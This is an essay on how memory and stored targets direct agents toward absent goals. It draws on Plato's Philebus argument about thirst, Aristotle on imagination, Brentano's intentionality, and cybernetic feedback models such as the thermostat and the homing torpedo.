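# How memory directs an agent toward goals that are not present

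## Goals, present states and memory

People and other animals spend much of their time pursuing things that are not in front of them. A bird flies to a nest it cannot see, and a thirsty rat runs to the place where it drank yesterday. Plato thought this needed explaining, and argued that a thirsty person desires through memory. In the twentieth century, biologists, psychologists and engineers studied it with experiments and machines. They all face the same difficulty, which is that only something present can move an agent, and the goal is not present. Something else must guide the agent instead, and memory is the obvious candidate.

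Suppose a woman is halfway to the bus stop when she realises that she has left her keys on the kitchen table, so she turns round. She cannot see the keys from the street, and the pavement would look the same if they were in her pocket. Yet they affect her whole route. She turns left at the corner because the house is that way, takes the side street if the road is closed, and walks through the hall to the kitchen without stopping. If she found the keys in her coat on the way, she would head for the bus again.

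Her *current state* is the condition she is in now, out in the street without her keys. The term also covers her own estimate of that condition, which may be mistaken. Her *target*, or goal, is the condition that her behaviour tends to bring about, in this case having the keys in her hand. A *stored target* is an internal state that specifies the target, persists while she cannot sense it, and affects what she does. Psychologists often call this internal state a "goal". Noba's textbook chapter *Motives and Goals* defines a goal as the cognitive representation of a desired state. The stored target differs from the target because it already exists while she is in the street, before she has the keys in her hand.

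The separation also removes the old worry that explaining behaviour by its goal makes a later event cause an earlier one. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes the biologist Ernst Mayr's answer, which is that a program encoding the endpoint exists before the process begins. Philosophers who explain action by an agent's intention answer the worry in much the same way. Both answers put the cause before its effect, but they don't explain how anything inside an agent comes to specify something outside it.

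### Three kinds of absence

The keys are *out of sensory range*. They exist, they are somewhere in particular, and the woman could check on them by going there.

Other targets *do not yet exist*. A cook who sets out to make soup cannot find that soup by travelling. She also has no memory trace of it, because it has never affected her, so at best she draws on traces of earlier soups. Strictly, almost every target is a condition that does not hold yet, since otherwise the agent would have nothing left to do. The label is therefore most useful when the object itself does not yet exist.

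A target can also be the opposite of the agent's present bodily state. A thirsty person is short of water and seeks to have enough. Someone who packs a lunch straight after a large breakfast is preparing for hunger while full. The absence is odder here than in the case of the keys, because the body supplies plenty of information, all of it about the present state rather than the one the agent is seeking or preparing for.

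The limiting case is a target that does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* observes that a person can want a fountain of eternal youth and look for one, though nobody can stumble across one unless it exists. Animals can be in the same position, as in Okasha's example of a salmon swimming home to the stream of its birth after the stream has dried up. Or suppose that the woman's brother has taken her keys to work. Her walk home is the same until she reaches the kitchen, whether or not the keys are on the table, so the keys on the table cannot be what steers her on the way.

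### Being directed at what does not exist

Philosophers call the property of being about, or directed at, something *intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing it with intention in the everyday sense. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds all have intentionality. So does a man's fear of a burglar who is not there, even if he is lying in bed and doing nothing on purpose.

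Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. In an appendix he added in 1911, he observed that ordinary relations, such as one thing being larger than another, require both things to exist. When someone thinks of something, however, the thinker must exist, but "the object of his thinking need not exist at all." Brentano went on to doubt that thinking of something is a relation, and suggested the term "quasi-relational".

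Many summaries confuse Brentano's point about missing objects with his earlier and more famous phrase, "intentional inexistence". Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that this is a misreading. In 1874 the phrase meant existence *in* the mental act, and Brentano applied it to every object of thought, not just to nonexistent ones. He later changed his view. The point about missing objects belongs to this later period and does not depend on his earlier view that the objects of thought are inside the mind.

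In *Perceiving*, Chisholm proposed a test for whether a sentence is intentional. A simple sentence that names or describes something is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies either that the thing exists or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes because he could have looked even if there were none, but "Diogenes sits in his tub" fails because it implies that there is a tub. Chisholm did not confine this to people, noting that a horse can desire to be fed even though nobody is going to feed it.

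He also thought that we can always describe merely physical things without such sentences. We may say that a cash register "knows" that 7 and 5 are 12, but this means only that pressing the keys marked 7 and 5 yields a slip marked 12. Anyone who credits an ant or a rat with a stored target faces a challenge, because talk of the target might be paraphrased away just as easily. Theories of representation and agency are attempts to specify when it can't be.

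### The control loop

Brentano's observation does not explain how a state directed at an absent thing could move a body toward it. The simplest model of this comes from control engineering, which deals with self-correcting machines. The model has four parts: a current state, a target, a comparison between them, and an action that depends on the result.

A household thermostat has all four. In the example in Hanover College's *PSY/CS330 Human Factors* (2001), a set of course notes, someone has set the dial to 72 degrees and the thermometer on the wall reads 73. The setting is the *reference value*, the value with which the system compares its input. With *r* for the reference value, *x* for the reading and *e* for the error, the comparison is a subtraction:

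*e* = *r* − *x* = 72 − 73 = −1

The error is negative because the air is too warm, so the furnace stays off. If somebody opens a window in January and the reading falls to 68, the error becomes 72 − 68 = 4 and the furnace comes on. The error shrinks to 2 as the air warms to 70, and at 72 it reaches zero and the furnace shuts off. (Real thermostats usually allow a little slack so that the furnace does not keep switching on and off.) The thermostat responds only to the difference between setting and reading, whatever its cause, so the same device copes with an open door, a cold night or a house full of guests.

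This is *negative feedback*, in which the difference between the current state and the target drives action that reduces the difference. If the furnace were wired backwards, so that it ran whenever the air was too warm, the reading would climb from 73 to 74 to 75 and the error would grow from −1 to −2 to −3. This positive feedback would move the room further from the setting.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed that purposeful behaviour in general works by negative feedback. A person who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, they pointed out, not the sequence of muscle contractions, and the movement corrects itself along the way. They compared a badly adjusted machine, which overshoots and then overcorrects, with patients who have damage to the cerebellum. Such a patient's hand swings in wider and wider arcs as the glass approaches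 the mouth, until the water spills. Nothing suggests that the patient has forgotten where the mouth is. An agent can miss its target because the correction is faulty, so a miss alone is poor evidence of a missing memory.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors also held that attaining a goal requires "some signals from the goal" at some time. For the keys, this is true only because of the words "at some time". Light from the keys reached the woman's eyes this morning when she put the keys down, but no signal has come from them since. For that light to affect her steps now, she must have retained something from it, and the 1943 paper does not explain how. The requirement fails for the fountain of youth, because no signal ever came from it. According to Okasha, such failures, where the goal object does not exist, undermine any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone.

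The thermostat suggests a way to repair the claim. When the room is at 68 degrees and the dial is set to 72, the sensor measures the current temperature and receives no signal from air at 72. The target is set on the dial. A feedback loop can therefore move toward an absent state if it has information about the current state and a fixed reference value. In the woman's case, the current state is her estimate of her position, the target is the keys in the kitchen, and comparing the two gives a direction to walk. This is only a model, and Okasha allows that some animals do compare an inner goal state with their actual state, but adds that not all goal-directed animal behaviour works this way.

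### Settings that nobody learned

A feedback loop with a fixed reference value can correct for disturbances without remembering anything. For example, the human body regulates the water content of the blood, with a goal of 90 per cent, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel used as a textbook case of a goal-directed process. Nobody learns that figure, because evolution supplied the regulating mechanism, much as a designer supplies a machine with its settings. The woman, however, acquired her target this morning by putting her keys on a table.

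*Memory* here means a lasting change left by an earlier event that can affect later behaviour. The agent must also have acquired the target through its own experience. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet this second condition, because although turning the dial leaves a lasting change, a person set the target. A thermostat that worked out its own schedule from months of the household's adjustments would be a harder case, and there may be no clear answer.

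Living things get their goals from both inheritance and experience. Mayr distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are inherited and fixed, from open programs, which an animal's experience can modify, and he thought most complex animal behaviour came from open ones. Okasha is unpersuaded by the idea of genetic programs because genes respond too much to their surroundings to resemble a stored list of instructions. Even if that criticism is right, inherited targets can still be distinguished from acquired ones. A salmon's tendency to return to its birth stream may well be inherited, but which stream that is depends on where the fish hatched.

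Even when experience supplied the target, several kinds of memory could be responsible. The woman may use *episodic memory*, memory of particular past events as experienced, to recall setting the keys down beside the fruit bowl while the phone rang. Or she may recall nothing of this morning and use *semantic memory*, general knowledge not tied to any occasion of learning it, to know that her keys live on the kitchen table, as she knows that Paris is in France. Years of coming through that door may also have given her a habit of walking to the table, which would bring her to the keys without her thinking of them. Her walk might look the same to an observer in all three cases.

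### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Biologists and psychologists mean different things by *goal-directed behaviour*. In the broad sense, it is behaviour that persists toward an outcome and corrects for disturbance, whatever mechanism produces it. Nagel named two marks of such behaviour. Plasticity means that the system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it compensates when knocked off course. Neither mark is quite sufficient alone. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, but few people would say it was trying to get there, so Nagel added a condition to exclude results that follow from simple physical law. Okasha doubts that any definition of this kind has succeeded.

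*Goal-directed action*, in the narrow sense, is action controlled by knowledge of its outcome and by the outcome's present value. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, turn this into two tests. The action must be sensitive to changes in its causal relation to its consequences, and to changes in what those consequences are worth. Suppose the woman's brother rings to say he has the keys. Going home would no longer get them, so if she turns round again, her walk passes the first test. Suppose instead her landlord rings to say he has changed the locks. The keys are still where she left them but are now useless, so if she gives up the errand, her walk passes the second test. Someone acting from habit would carry on to the table after either call.

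Okasha points out that an insect flying toward a light is goal-directed in the broad sense, yet researchers on animal minds use it as their standard contrast to goal-directed action. Much apparent disagreement about whether animals have goals comes from confusing the broad and narrow senses, but some disagreement is real. Okasha finds the causal requirement too strict, and would count behaviour as goal-directed in the psychological sense when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. He concedes that this criterion is vaguer, which is a serious drawback because an experimenter can change what a lever delivers more easily than show that every rival explanation has failed. The stricter tests also have a weakness, since an animal that fails them may be acting from habit or, as Balleine and Dezfouli caution, may just be confused or forgetful.

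### Five questions

Behavior alone may not show whether an animal is pursuing a remembered target, because a simpler mechanism can produce similar behavior. Hunting spiders of the genus *Portia*, for example, make long detours to reach their prey and lose sight of it on the way. Okasha reports experiments suggesting that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view. Establishing that an agent is using a stored target requires answering five questions.

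1. **What is the target?** It need not be the benefit that the behaviour brings. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water through the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant, which researchers can confirm with artificial lamps. The advantage to the plankton is probably something that goes along with light level, such as avoiding predators.
2. **Where is it stored?** The answer might be a dial, a pattern of activity in a few nerve cells, or a lasting change in the connections between them. For the spider, if those experiments are right, it is nowhere.
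3. **How did it get there?** A designer or evolution may have fixed it, or the agent may have acquired it through experience. If experience supplied it, there is the further matter of which kind of memory holds it.
4. **What compares it with the present?** A stored target that nothing compares with the current state is idle. The woman could remember perfectly well where her keys are and still walk on to the bus, if it never struck her that she was without them.
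5. **What happens when it is wrong or missing?** If her brother has moved the keys, a woman guided by memory goes to the empty table. If she has forgotten where she left them, she searches the house. An experimenter can arrange both situations for an animal, by moving the food or by interfering with the memory, and then watch where it goes.

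## Plato's argument that a thirsty person desires through memory

A thirsty man's body is losing water and he feels the loss, yet he wants to be replenished. Plato concluded that this desire cannot belong to the man's body, and that his soul must use memory to grasp what he wants.

The argument comes in Plato's *Philebus*, a dialogue in which Socrates and a young man named Protarchus discuss whether pleasure or wisdom makes for the better life. Socrates proposes that an animal feels pain when its natural condition breaks down and pleasure when that condition returns. Thirst is a breakdown and drinking is a restoration. But people also enjoy looking forward to a drink, before anything has begun to restore their bodies, and Socrates wants to know how the soul manages this by itself. ("Soul" here means roughly whatever in a living thing perceives, remembers and wants. Other animals have one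 too.)

Plato starts with perception. Some things that happen to the body die out before they reach the soul, and the animal never notices them. Perception occurs when something disturbs body and soul together. Memory is "the preservation of perception". Plato distinguishes it from recollection, in which the soul, without the body's help, brings back an experience the two once shared or recovers a memory it had lost.

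In his translation and commentary, *Philebus*, Gosling (1975) takes memory to be the capacity to recall and recollection to be the occasions of recalling. He finds it unclear whether Plato thinks a person who recalls a drink must in some way relive the experience or need only describe it correctly. In the terms of modern psychology, the text leaves open whether the thirsty man uses episodic or semantic memory.

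### The argument in steps

Socrates reaches his conclusion through a series of short questions, which come to this:

1. A thirsty person is emptying, that is, losing moisture.
2. Thirst is a desire, and what the thirsty person desires is filling with drink.
3. So he desires the opposite of what he is undergoing.
4. Whoever desires, desires something, so something in the thirsty person must be in touch with filling.
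5. It cannot be his body, because his body is emptying.
6. So it is his soul.
7. His soul is not perceiving any filling, and its only other means is memory.
8. So his soul is in touch with filling through memory.

Socrates then extends the result to every living creature. Each strives toward the opposite of its body's condition, which shows that it remembers that opposite. He concludes that all impulse and desire belong to the soul, and that the body does not hunger or thirst.

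Step 2 corrects something Plato had written earlier. Ganson (2001), in *Appetitive Desire in Later Plato*, points out that in the *Republic* thirst is simply a desire for drink. In the *Philebus* Socrates is looking for what hunger, thirst and similar desires have in common. A jug of water has little in common with a loaf, but filling up on either one reverses a loss in the body. On Ganson's reconstruction, perceiving the loss triggers a memory of the opposite change, which the animal has perceived before, and the appetite is for that change. The animal needs no belief about what is good for it. It wants the filling because filling is pleasant, although the gods who designed it gave it appetites to keep its body healthy. The target of the appetite therefore differs from its benefit, as it does for the plankton that keep to a steady level of light.

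The word translated as "desire", *epithumia*, also has a narrow meaning here. According to Gosling, it covers only the wish to make good a lack that one feels, so it leaves out a child's sudden urge to paint on a blank wall. Verity Harte, who has written at length on the passage, told Fitch in *The Shape of the Dialogue as a Whole* that she would now translate it as "appetitive desire". The argument is therefore about one kind of absent target, the opposite of the agent's present bodily state. It does not cover a woman going home for her keys, because she is not trying to fill a bodily lack.

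### The first thirst

Between steps 3 and 4, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, Socrates asks how a man who is "empty for the first time" could apprehend filling by perception or memory, if he is not experiencing it now and never has. Protarchus answers that it is impossible. A few lines later, though, the two agree that a thirsty person does apprehend filling, through memory. It seems, then, that a newborn baby who is thirsty for the first time cannot apprehend filling and yet must.

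The difficulty remains in Fowler's translation, which Perseus has online. Its phrase "empty at first" could suggest that Socrates means anyone who is starting to feel thirsty, but the man it describes has still never felt fullness before.

If desire depends on memory, it is unclear how a newborn can desire to be filled for the first time. Iwata (2018), in *Plato's Recollection Argument in the Philebus*, reports that most scholars, among them Dorothea Frede, Gosling and Harte, resolve this puzzle by denying that the newborn desires anything yet. On their reading, he feels only distress until somebody feeds him. The filling is pleasant, and his soul keeps the perception as a memory, so the next time he is empty, he wants to be filled.

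Gosling thinks the argument depends on this contrast. The baby's body is in the same state on both occasions, but he has a desire only on the second, so no description of his bodily state could explain the desire. To desire the quenching of thirst, he must retain an earlier perception of quenching, recall it, and move toward being filled.

Iwata objects that Socrates has just said that whoever is emptying desires to be filled, and has made no exception for babies. He also thinks the question about the first emptying would be a digression, since Socrates goes on to prove anyway that desire requires memory. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates speaks of an inborn desire for pleasures, and in the *Laws* the main speaker claims that all animals want food and drink as soon as they are born. Iwata adds that a baby with no appetite would not suck even if its mother put it to the breast.

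The practical worry is the weakest of these objections, because newborns suck by reflex and could get their first filling without desiring it. Psychologists have since tested on rats whether thirst guides an animal to water before it has ever drunk. The charge of digression can also be answered, because on Gosling's account the newborn provides a comparison in which the bodily state stays the same and only the memory differs, and nothing later in the passage does that. The objection from the *Laws* is harder to answer. Plato changed his mind about thirst between dialogues, as step 2 shows, but the *Laws* is a late work like the *Philebus*, and its speaker uses the same word, *epithumia*, for what newborn animals have.

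Sylvain Delcomminette and James Warren, among others, suggest that the memory comes from before the first emptying. A baby who is drying out was full a little earlier, so his soul may remember being full and want to return to that state. This explanation will appeal to anyone who thinks of desire as a feedback loop, because it makes the target a condition, like 72 degrees, whereas step 2 makes it a process, like warming up.

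This reading conflicts with Socrates' own definitions. Memory preserves perception, and perception requires a disturbance that reaches the soul. A body in its natural condition is neither breaking down nor recovering, so, as Iwata argues, the soul perceives nothing in that condition that memory could preserve. Later in the dialogue Socrates says that the soul desires *states* opposite to the body's, which might favour Delcomminette and Warren, but Iwata takes this as a loose way of saying that the soul desires to return to those states.

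Iwata holds that the newborn desires filling and remembers it from before birth. On his reading, Socrates' question is serious and Protarchus answers it too quickly. Iwata cites two of Plato's other arguments for comparison. In the *Meno*, a slave boy who has never studied geometry arrives at a geometrical truth. In the *Phaedo*, people compare the things they see with perfect standards they have never seen. In both, people do something that their experience in this life cannot explain, and Plato infers that they remember something from before birth.

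Iwata uses the creation story in the *Timaeus* to explain what a newborn could be remembering. In that story, the gods bind an immortal soul into a body, and nourishment streams in and out so violently that it disrupts and restores the body's natural condition. The soul thus undergoes a primitive kind of emptying and filling before the baby's first drink. The gods also build a mortal part of the soul, in which they combine pleasure and pain with perception and "all-venturing lust". Iwata concludes that humans are born with traces of this early filling, and that a thirsty baby relies on them without consciously recalling anything.

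Iwata admits that the *Timaeus* doesn't mention memory's part in this, and that strictly the story concerns only the first human beings. He must also read Socrates' words about a man who has never experienced filling as meaning only that the man has never eaten or drunk. But if the gods put the trace into every human soul, then no baby acquired it through its own experience, and it looks less like a memory than like an inherited setting, such as the reference value for the blood's water content. Iwata would then have rescued Plato's claim about newborns by using "memory" for things that nobody learned.

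The disagreement also affects how to translate Socrates's conclusion that the *archē* of every animal belongs to the soul. The word can mean an origin or a rule. Fowler translates it as "ruling principle" and Jowett as "moving principle". If desire goes back to a first drink, which body and soul experienced together, the soul can hardly be the sole origin of what the animal does. According to Iwata, this is why Harte prefers "rule", meaning that the soul has the authority to direct the body back to its natural condition. Iwata thinks the memory comes before any drink, so he can keep "origin", the more usual sense in such a context. This counts slightly in his favour. On the whole, though, the view that desire begins after a first filling fits the *Philebus* better, since it accepts both the definition of memory and Protarchus's answer as stated, while Iwata's view agrees better with what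 Plato wrote about newborns in other dialogues.

### Must a desire be in touch with its object?

The phrase "in touch with" in step 4 translates a Greek verb for touching or grasping. Taken literally, the step is false, because the filling that the thirsty man wants has not happened, and if the well is dry it never will. Brentano's point that the object of a thought need not exist applies to desires too. Memory doesn't remove the problem, because it connects the man with the water he drank yesterday, while he wants another filling of the same kind. Memory can at most specify that kind. Understood this way, step 4 requires only that something in the man specifies what he desires, which would be a stored target.

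Desire may not require even this much. A baby could cry when empty and stop when full without anything in him that specifies being full. His parents would say he wanted milk, but they would need to mean only that milk ends the crying. Kahn (1987), in *Plato's Theory of Desire*, a study of Plato's earlier dialogues, maintains that even the most elementary thirst requires recognising its object as drinkable, so every appetite involves some cognition. But an animal can recognise water as drinkable when it is under its nose, and that ability would not explain why a man heads for a well two fields away when he can neither see nor hear water. Step 4 is much more convincing for desires that steer an agent toward something out of reach than for a restlessness that the right event ends.

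It is also uncertain what kind of claim Socrates is making, and Gosling distinguishes two possibilities. Socrates may be explaining what certain sentences mean. "He is thirsty" would then imply that the man's body lacks something, while "he desires a drink" would imply that he remembers a past lack being filled. This reading leaves open whether some bodily condition produces the desire. Or Socrates may be making a claim about causes, that thirst has a bodily cause and desire does not. Gosling thinks Plato did not generally separate the two kinds of claim, so asking which he meant is anachronistic.

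Plato's argument gives some support to the conclusion that the body does not thirst, if this means only that a bodily lack doesn't by itself specify what would relieve it. It gives no support to the stronger claim that the body has no part in producing the desire. A man who remembers drinking but whose body is not short of water usually won't go looking for a drink. Harte made a related point when she remarked to Fitch that embodied creatures would fare badly if they had no way of registering dehydration. In a feedback loop, memory might supply the reference value, but the body would still have to supply the reading, without which there is no error to correct. If, as Gosling believes, present bodily lacks play no part in Plato's general explanation of desire, then Plato claimed more than his argument supports.

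### From "not perceived" to "remembered"

Steps 5 to 8 work by elimination. The thirsty man isn't perceiving filling, so he must be remembering it.

Steps 5 and 7 assume that someone who is emptying is not also perceiving a filling. But a man halfway through a glass of water perceives himself filling up and still wants the rest. Socrates later allows that a body can break down and recover at the same time, as when a person shivers and feels hot. Iwata cites this against scholars who defend step 5 on the principle that nothing undergoes opposites at once. He instead supplies a weaker premise, that the body can be in touch with filling only by perceiving it. With that premise, the argument holds for the man before his first swallow, when the target is wholly absent.

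A more serious weakness is that the argument overlooks alternatives to memory. Socrates asks how the soul could grasp what it desires except through memory, and Protarchus says that he can think of no other way. But an animal might inherit something that specifies water, or the feel of a full stomach. Someone who has never tasted salted liquorice can also want to try it because a friend has described it to her. She relies on memory to understand her friend's words, but she has no memory of the taste.

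The *Philebus* contains a third alternative. A few pages after the argument about thirst, Socrates compares the soul to a book in which a scribe writes statements and a painter then illustrates them. Rudebusch (2023), in *Plato's Philebus*, explains that the writing starts when a perception combines with a memory. A traveller sees a figure near a rock under a tree, matches it with his memory of statues made by herdsmen, and wrongly judges it to be a statue. Gosling applies the same process to thirst, with the perceived lack and the remembered filling together producing the judgement that a drink will be pleasant, which the painter then illustrates.

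Socrates' example of such a picture is a man who sees himself with a great heap of gold, delighted with his life. This man may never have owned any gold, but he has seen some and knows what it is to be delighted, so he can imagine the scene from things he remembers without remembering the scene itself. "Desire through memory" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the person remembers the very kind of thing he desires, or only that he has put the object together from things he remembers. The man with the gold fits the second description and perhaps not the first, while an inherited target would fit neither.

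### Aristotle on imagination

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, assigned the task of directing an agent toward absent goals to imagination, *phantasia*. Harte thinks the *Philebus*, among other works, heavily influenced Aristotle's writings on the soul. Like Plato in that dialogue, Aristotle was interested in how an animal comes to move toward something.

In the third book of *On the Soul* (*De Anima*), chapter 9, Aristotle asks what makes an animal move from place to place. Nutrition cannot be responsible, because plants have that power and stay where they are. Perception cannot be responsible either, since some animals perceive but stay fixed to one spot all their lives. Intellect is not enough, because a doctor may know how to heal without healing anyone. Desire alone is not enough, because people with self-control want things that they don't pursue. In chapter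 10 he concludes that movement comes from desire working together with thought, and he counts imagination as a kind of thought for this purpose. The object of desire sets the animal moving without moving itself, because the animal thinks of it or imagines it. He adds that no animal can desire without imagination.

Aristotle's word for desire, *orexis*, is broader than Plato's *epithumia*. Kahn explains that it covers rational wishes, the impulses of anger and pride, and bodily appetites, and that the *Republic* has no such general concept. Aristotle's account therefore does not have to start from a bodily lack, and it applies equally to the woman who wants her keys and the man who wants water.

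Earlier in the same book, Aristotle describes imagination as a change that active perception produces and that resembles that perception. It can persist after the object has gone, and it operates in dreams and when the eyes are closed. *On the Movement of Animals* (*De Motu Animalium*), chapters 6 to 8, connects imagination with the movement of the limbs. Imagination, which arises through either thought or perception, prepares the desire. The desire prepares bodily changes such as heating and chilling, and these prepare the parts that move. In his example, appetite supplies "I must drink", perception or imagination or thought supplies "this is drink", and the animal drinks at once. Aristotle also observes that people shudder at the mere thought of something frightening, and he infers that an imagined thing has some of the power of the real one.

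Aristotle's account avoids two of the difficulties in Socrates' argument. Aristotle holds that the body takes part in desire, so he need not deny that it thirsts. He also does not have to explain how contact with a past drink becomes a desire for a future one, because an image of drinking need not represent it as happening at any particular time.

Whether imagination in turn relies on memory depends partly on what one calls memory. If any lasting trace of an earlier event counts as memory, so does much of what Aristotle calls imagination, and his description of it comes close to Socrates' "preservation of perception". Aristotle uses the word more strictly. In *On Memory*, he argues that a person remembers only when he takes an image as a likeness of something he encountered before and senses that time has passed. He compares the image to a painting of an animal, which one can see simply as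 an animal or as a portrait of a particular one. A thirsty dog might imagine drinking without connecting the image to any past drink. Its imagination would then depend on earlier perceptions, but in Aristotle's sense the dog would not be remembering them.

Imagination can also go beyond what the animal has perceived. In *On the Soul* III.11, Aristotle says that animals capable of deliberation can make one image out of several. A cook could imagine a new soup by combining the taste of last week's leeks with the smell of a neighbour's broth.

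The newborn is still a problem, because if imagination is what perception leaves behind, a baby who has never felt filling has nothing from which to imagine it. Aristotle discusses a similar case, that of animals whose only sense is touch. They feel pleasure and pain, so they must have appetite, and appetite requires imagination. He suggests that they have imagination only in an indefinite way, just as their movements are indefinite. It is hard to see what an indefinite image would add. If discomfort makes such an animal move and it stops when the discomfort does, we can explain its behavior without supposing that anything in it specifies food or water.

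## Pursuit without a remembered target in the homing torpedo and the bacterium

A homing torpedo can follow a ship through every turn and hit it without storing anything about the ship. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* stores a chemical record of the last few seconds, which helps it swim toward food but does not specify food. Plato held that a creature needs memory to be in touch with what it is after. If a torpedo can be said to be after something, he was wrong. The bacterium shows that memory may help a creature pursue something without being a memory of that thing.

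The torpedo became a philosophical example through a 1943 paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. Many people regard the paper as the founding document of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The three men wanted scientists to be able to speak of purpose again without supposing that the future causes the past. They proposed to study only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, deliberately leaving out what was inside the object.

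### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues divided behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is *active* when the object supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone behaves passively. Active behaviour is *purposeful* when an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, and feedback behaviour by whether it is predictive. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is about to be. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict both the target's path and the stone's.

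Under this scheme, many machines that people build for a purpose are not themselves purposeful. A clock runs in an orderly way but never moves toward a final condition, and a gun can be fired at random as easily as at a target. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is, in the 1943 paper's terms, "intrinsically purposeful".

These definitions are loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) pointed out that the definition of behaviour counts a perfectly still object as behaving if other things move around it.

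Rosenblueth and his co-authors suggested that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, yet they also allowed for purposeful behaviour without it. Their example is a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. The two claims are compatible if the signals can arrive at any time, since the snake saw the frog before it struck. But then the snake aims by something it retained from that look, if only for a fraction of a second, and we can't identify what it retained with a method that ignores the inside of the animal.

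### How a torpedo homes on a sound

The 1943 paper does not explain how a target-seeking torpedo works. In a simple design, the torpedo has an underwater microphone on each side of its nose and a rudder that responds to the difference in loudness between them. With *L* for the left reading and *R* for the right, the error is

*e* = *L* − *R*

The torpedo turns left when the error is positive and right when it is negative. Suppose the ship is to the left and the readings are 60 on the left and 52 on the right. The error is 8, so the torpedo turns left. As it turns, the readings converge, and when both reach 56 the rudder straightens. If the ship then veers to the right, the right-hand reading rises, the error becomes negative and the torpedo turns right to follow.

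The torpedo never needs an earlier reading. If an engineer wiped every trace of the last minute from its circuits, it would steer just as well by the next pair of readings. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) attribute this success to the field of sound around the ship. The field envelops the torpedo along its whole route, so the torpedo can start anywhere inside it and recover after being knocked off course. They think that goal-directed things in general depend on such a field. A dung beetle, for instance, uses the Milky Way to keep its bearings as it rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung pile at night.

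Now suppose that the ship's captain stops the engines and the ship falls silent. Both microphones read zero and the error is 0 − 0 = 0, exactly as it would be if the ship were dead ahead, so the torpedo runs straight on. It does not make for the place where the engines were last audible. (A designer could add a preset search pattern for such moments, but the torpedo would then run the same pattern whichever ship it had lost.)

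The torpedo has a reference value, equal readings, just as a thermostat has its setting. But equal readings do not specify contact with a ship, since an empty ocean also produces them. The reference value leads the torpedo to a ship only while the ship's noise makes the readings differ.

The torpedo follows the noise rather than the ship, so in the Second World War Allied ships towed noisemakers for acoustic torpedoes to chase. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that living things likewise start and stop their actions in response to a *marker* for the thing that matters, rather than the thing itself. The platelets that begin a blood clot respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein to which a wound reliably exposes them. They have no receptor for injury itself. Since a marker can occur without the thing it normally indicates, platelets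 can also start a clot where there is no wound, and block an artery.

The torpedo needs no memory because its microphones can detect its target even when the ship is out of sight. The torpedo is therefore not a model for pursuing something that sends out no signal.

### The mouse that is not there

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, but the mouse that lived there is dead and nothing will come out. Most people would say that the cat is trying to catch a mouse. Yet there is no mouse with which the cat could reach a definite correlation, and none to send it signals. If the 1943 definition is right, the cat is either doing nothing purposeful or pursuing something other than a mouse.

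Taylor pressed objections of this kind in 1950, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler, who supplied the cat example, later called the problem the difficulty of the missing goal-object. A defender of the 1943 paper might reply that the hole still smells of mouse. The smell would explain why the cat stays, and it would be a marker in Hill and colleagues' sense. But a cat with a cold might wait there because it caught and ate a mouse at that hole last week. The only relevant signals would then be the ones it received from that mouse a week ago.

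Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that he emphatically objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They held that an observer must be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without speculating about the nature of the agent. Cziko, in *The Engineering of Purpose*, quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a person was driving or the car was steering itself with mechanical sense organs and controls. They did not think the designer's intentions settled the matter either, since a weapon might turn out to be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

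Rosenblueth and Wiener's example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a mind can pursue a target in view. It does not help with the mousehole, because the man their two cars pursue is visible on the road. If he slips into a house, a human driver may park outside and wait for him, but a machine that steers by the light reflected from his coat has nothing left to steer by. The two cars, which had been behaving alike, now behave differently, and to explain why, we have to ask what the driver has retained that the machine has not. Rosenblueth and Wiener could fairly point out that this is still a difference in behaviour. But it appears only when the man is gone, so a definition of purpose must cover what a system would do in circumstances other than its present ones.

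### What the cat would do

Later philosophers therefore asked what the cat would do if a mouse came out. On this view, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, chasing it if necessary. The account is *counterfactual*. It depends on what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, so it can apply even when there is no mouse.

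Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, considers this the best hope for systems theories, which define goal-directedness by how a system behaves and is organised. Ernest Nagel's theory is one of these, and its two marks of goal-directedness are plasticity and persistence. All systems theories face what Tugby calls the *problem of failure*. If a system has a goal because it reaches an outcome by various routes and despite obstacles, it is hard to say what makes a system goal-directed if it never reaches the outcome.

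The counterfactual account gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the cat is waiting for a mouse, but its owner would put down a plate of salmon the instant a mouse appeared. The cat would turn to the salmon and the mouse would escape. Adding the condition that the animal must keep its present desires does not solve the problem. A bird of prey that lives among confusing shadows might always wound its prey and never kill it, so it would not reach its goal even though its desires stayed the same.

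The account can also imply that an animal has a goal it does not have. Scheffler pointed out that his cat would go after a bowl of cream if one were within range, but this hardly shows that it is crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

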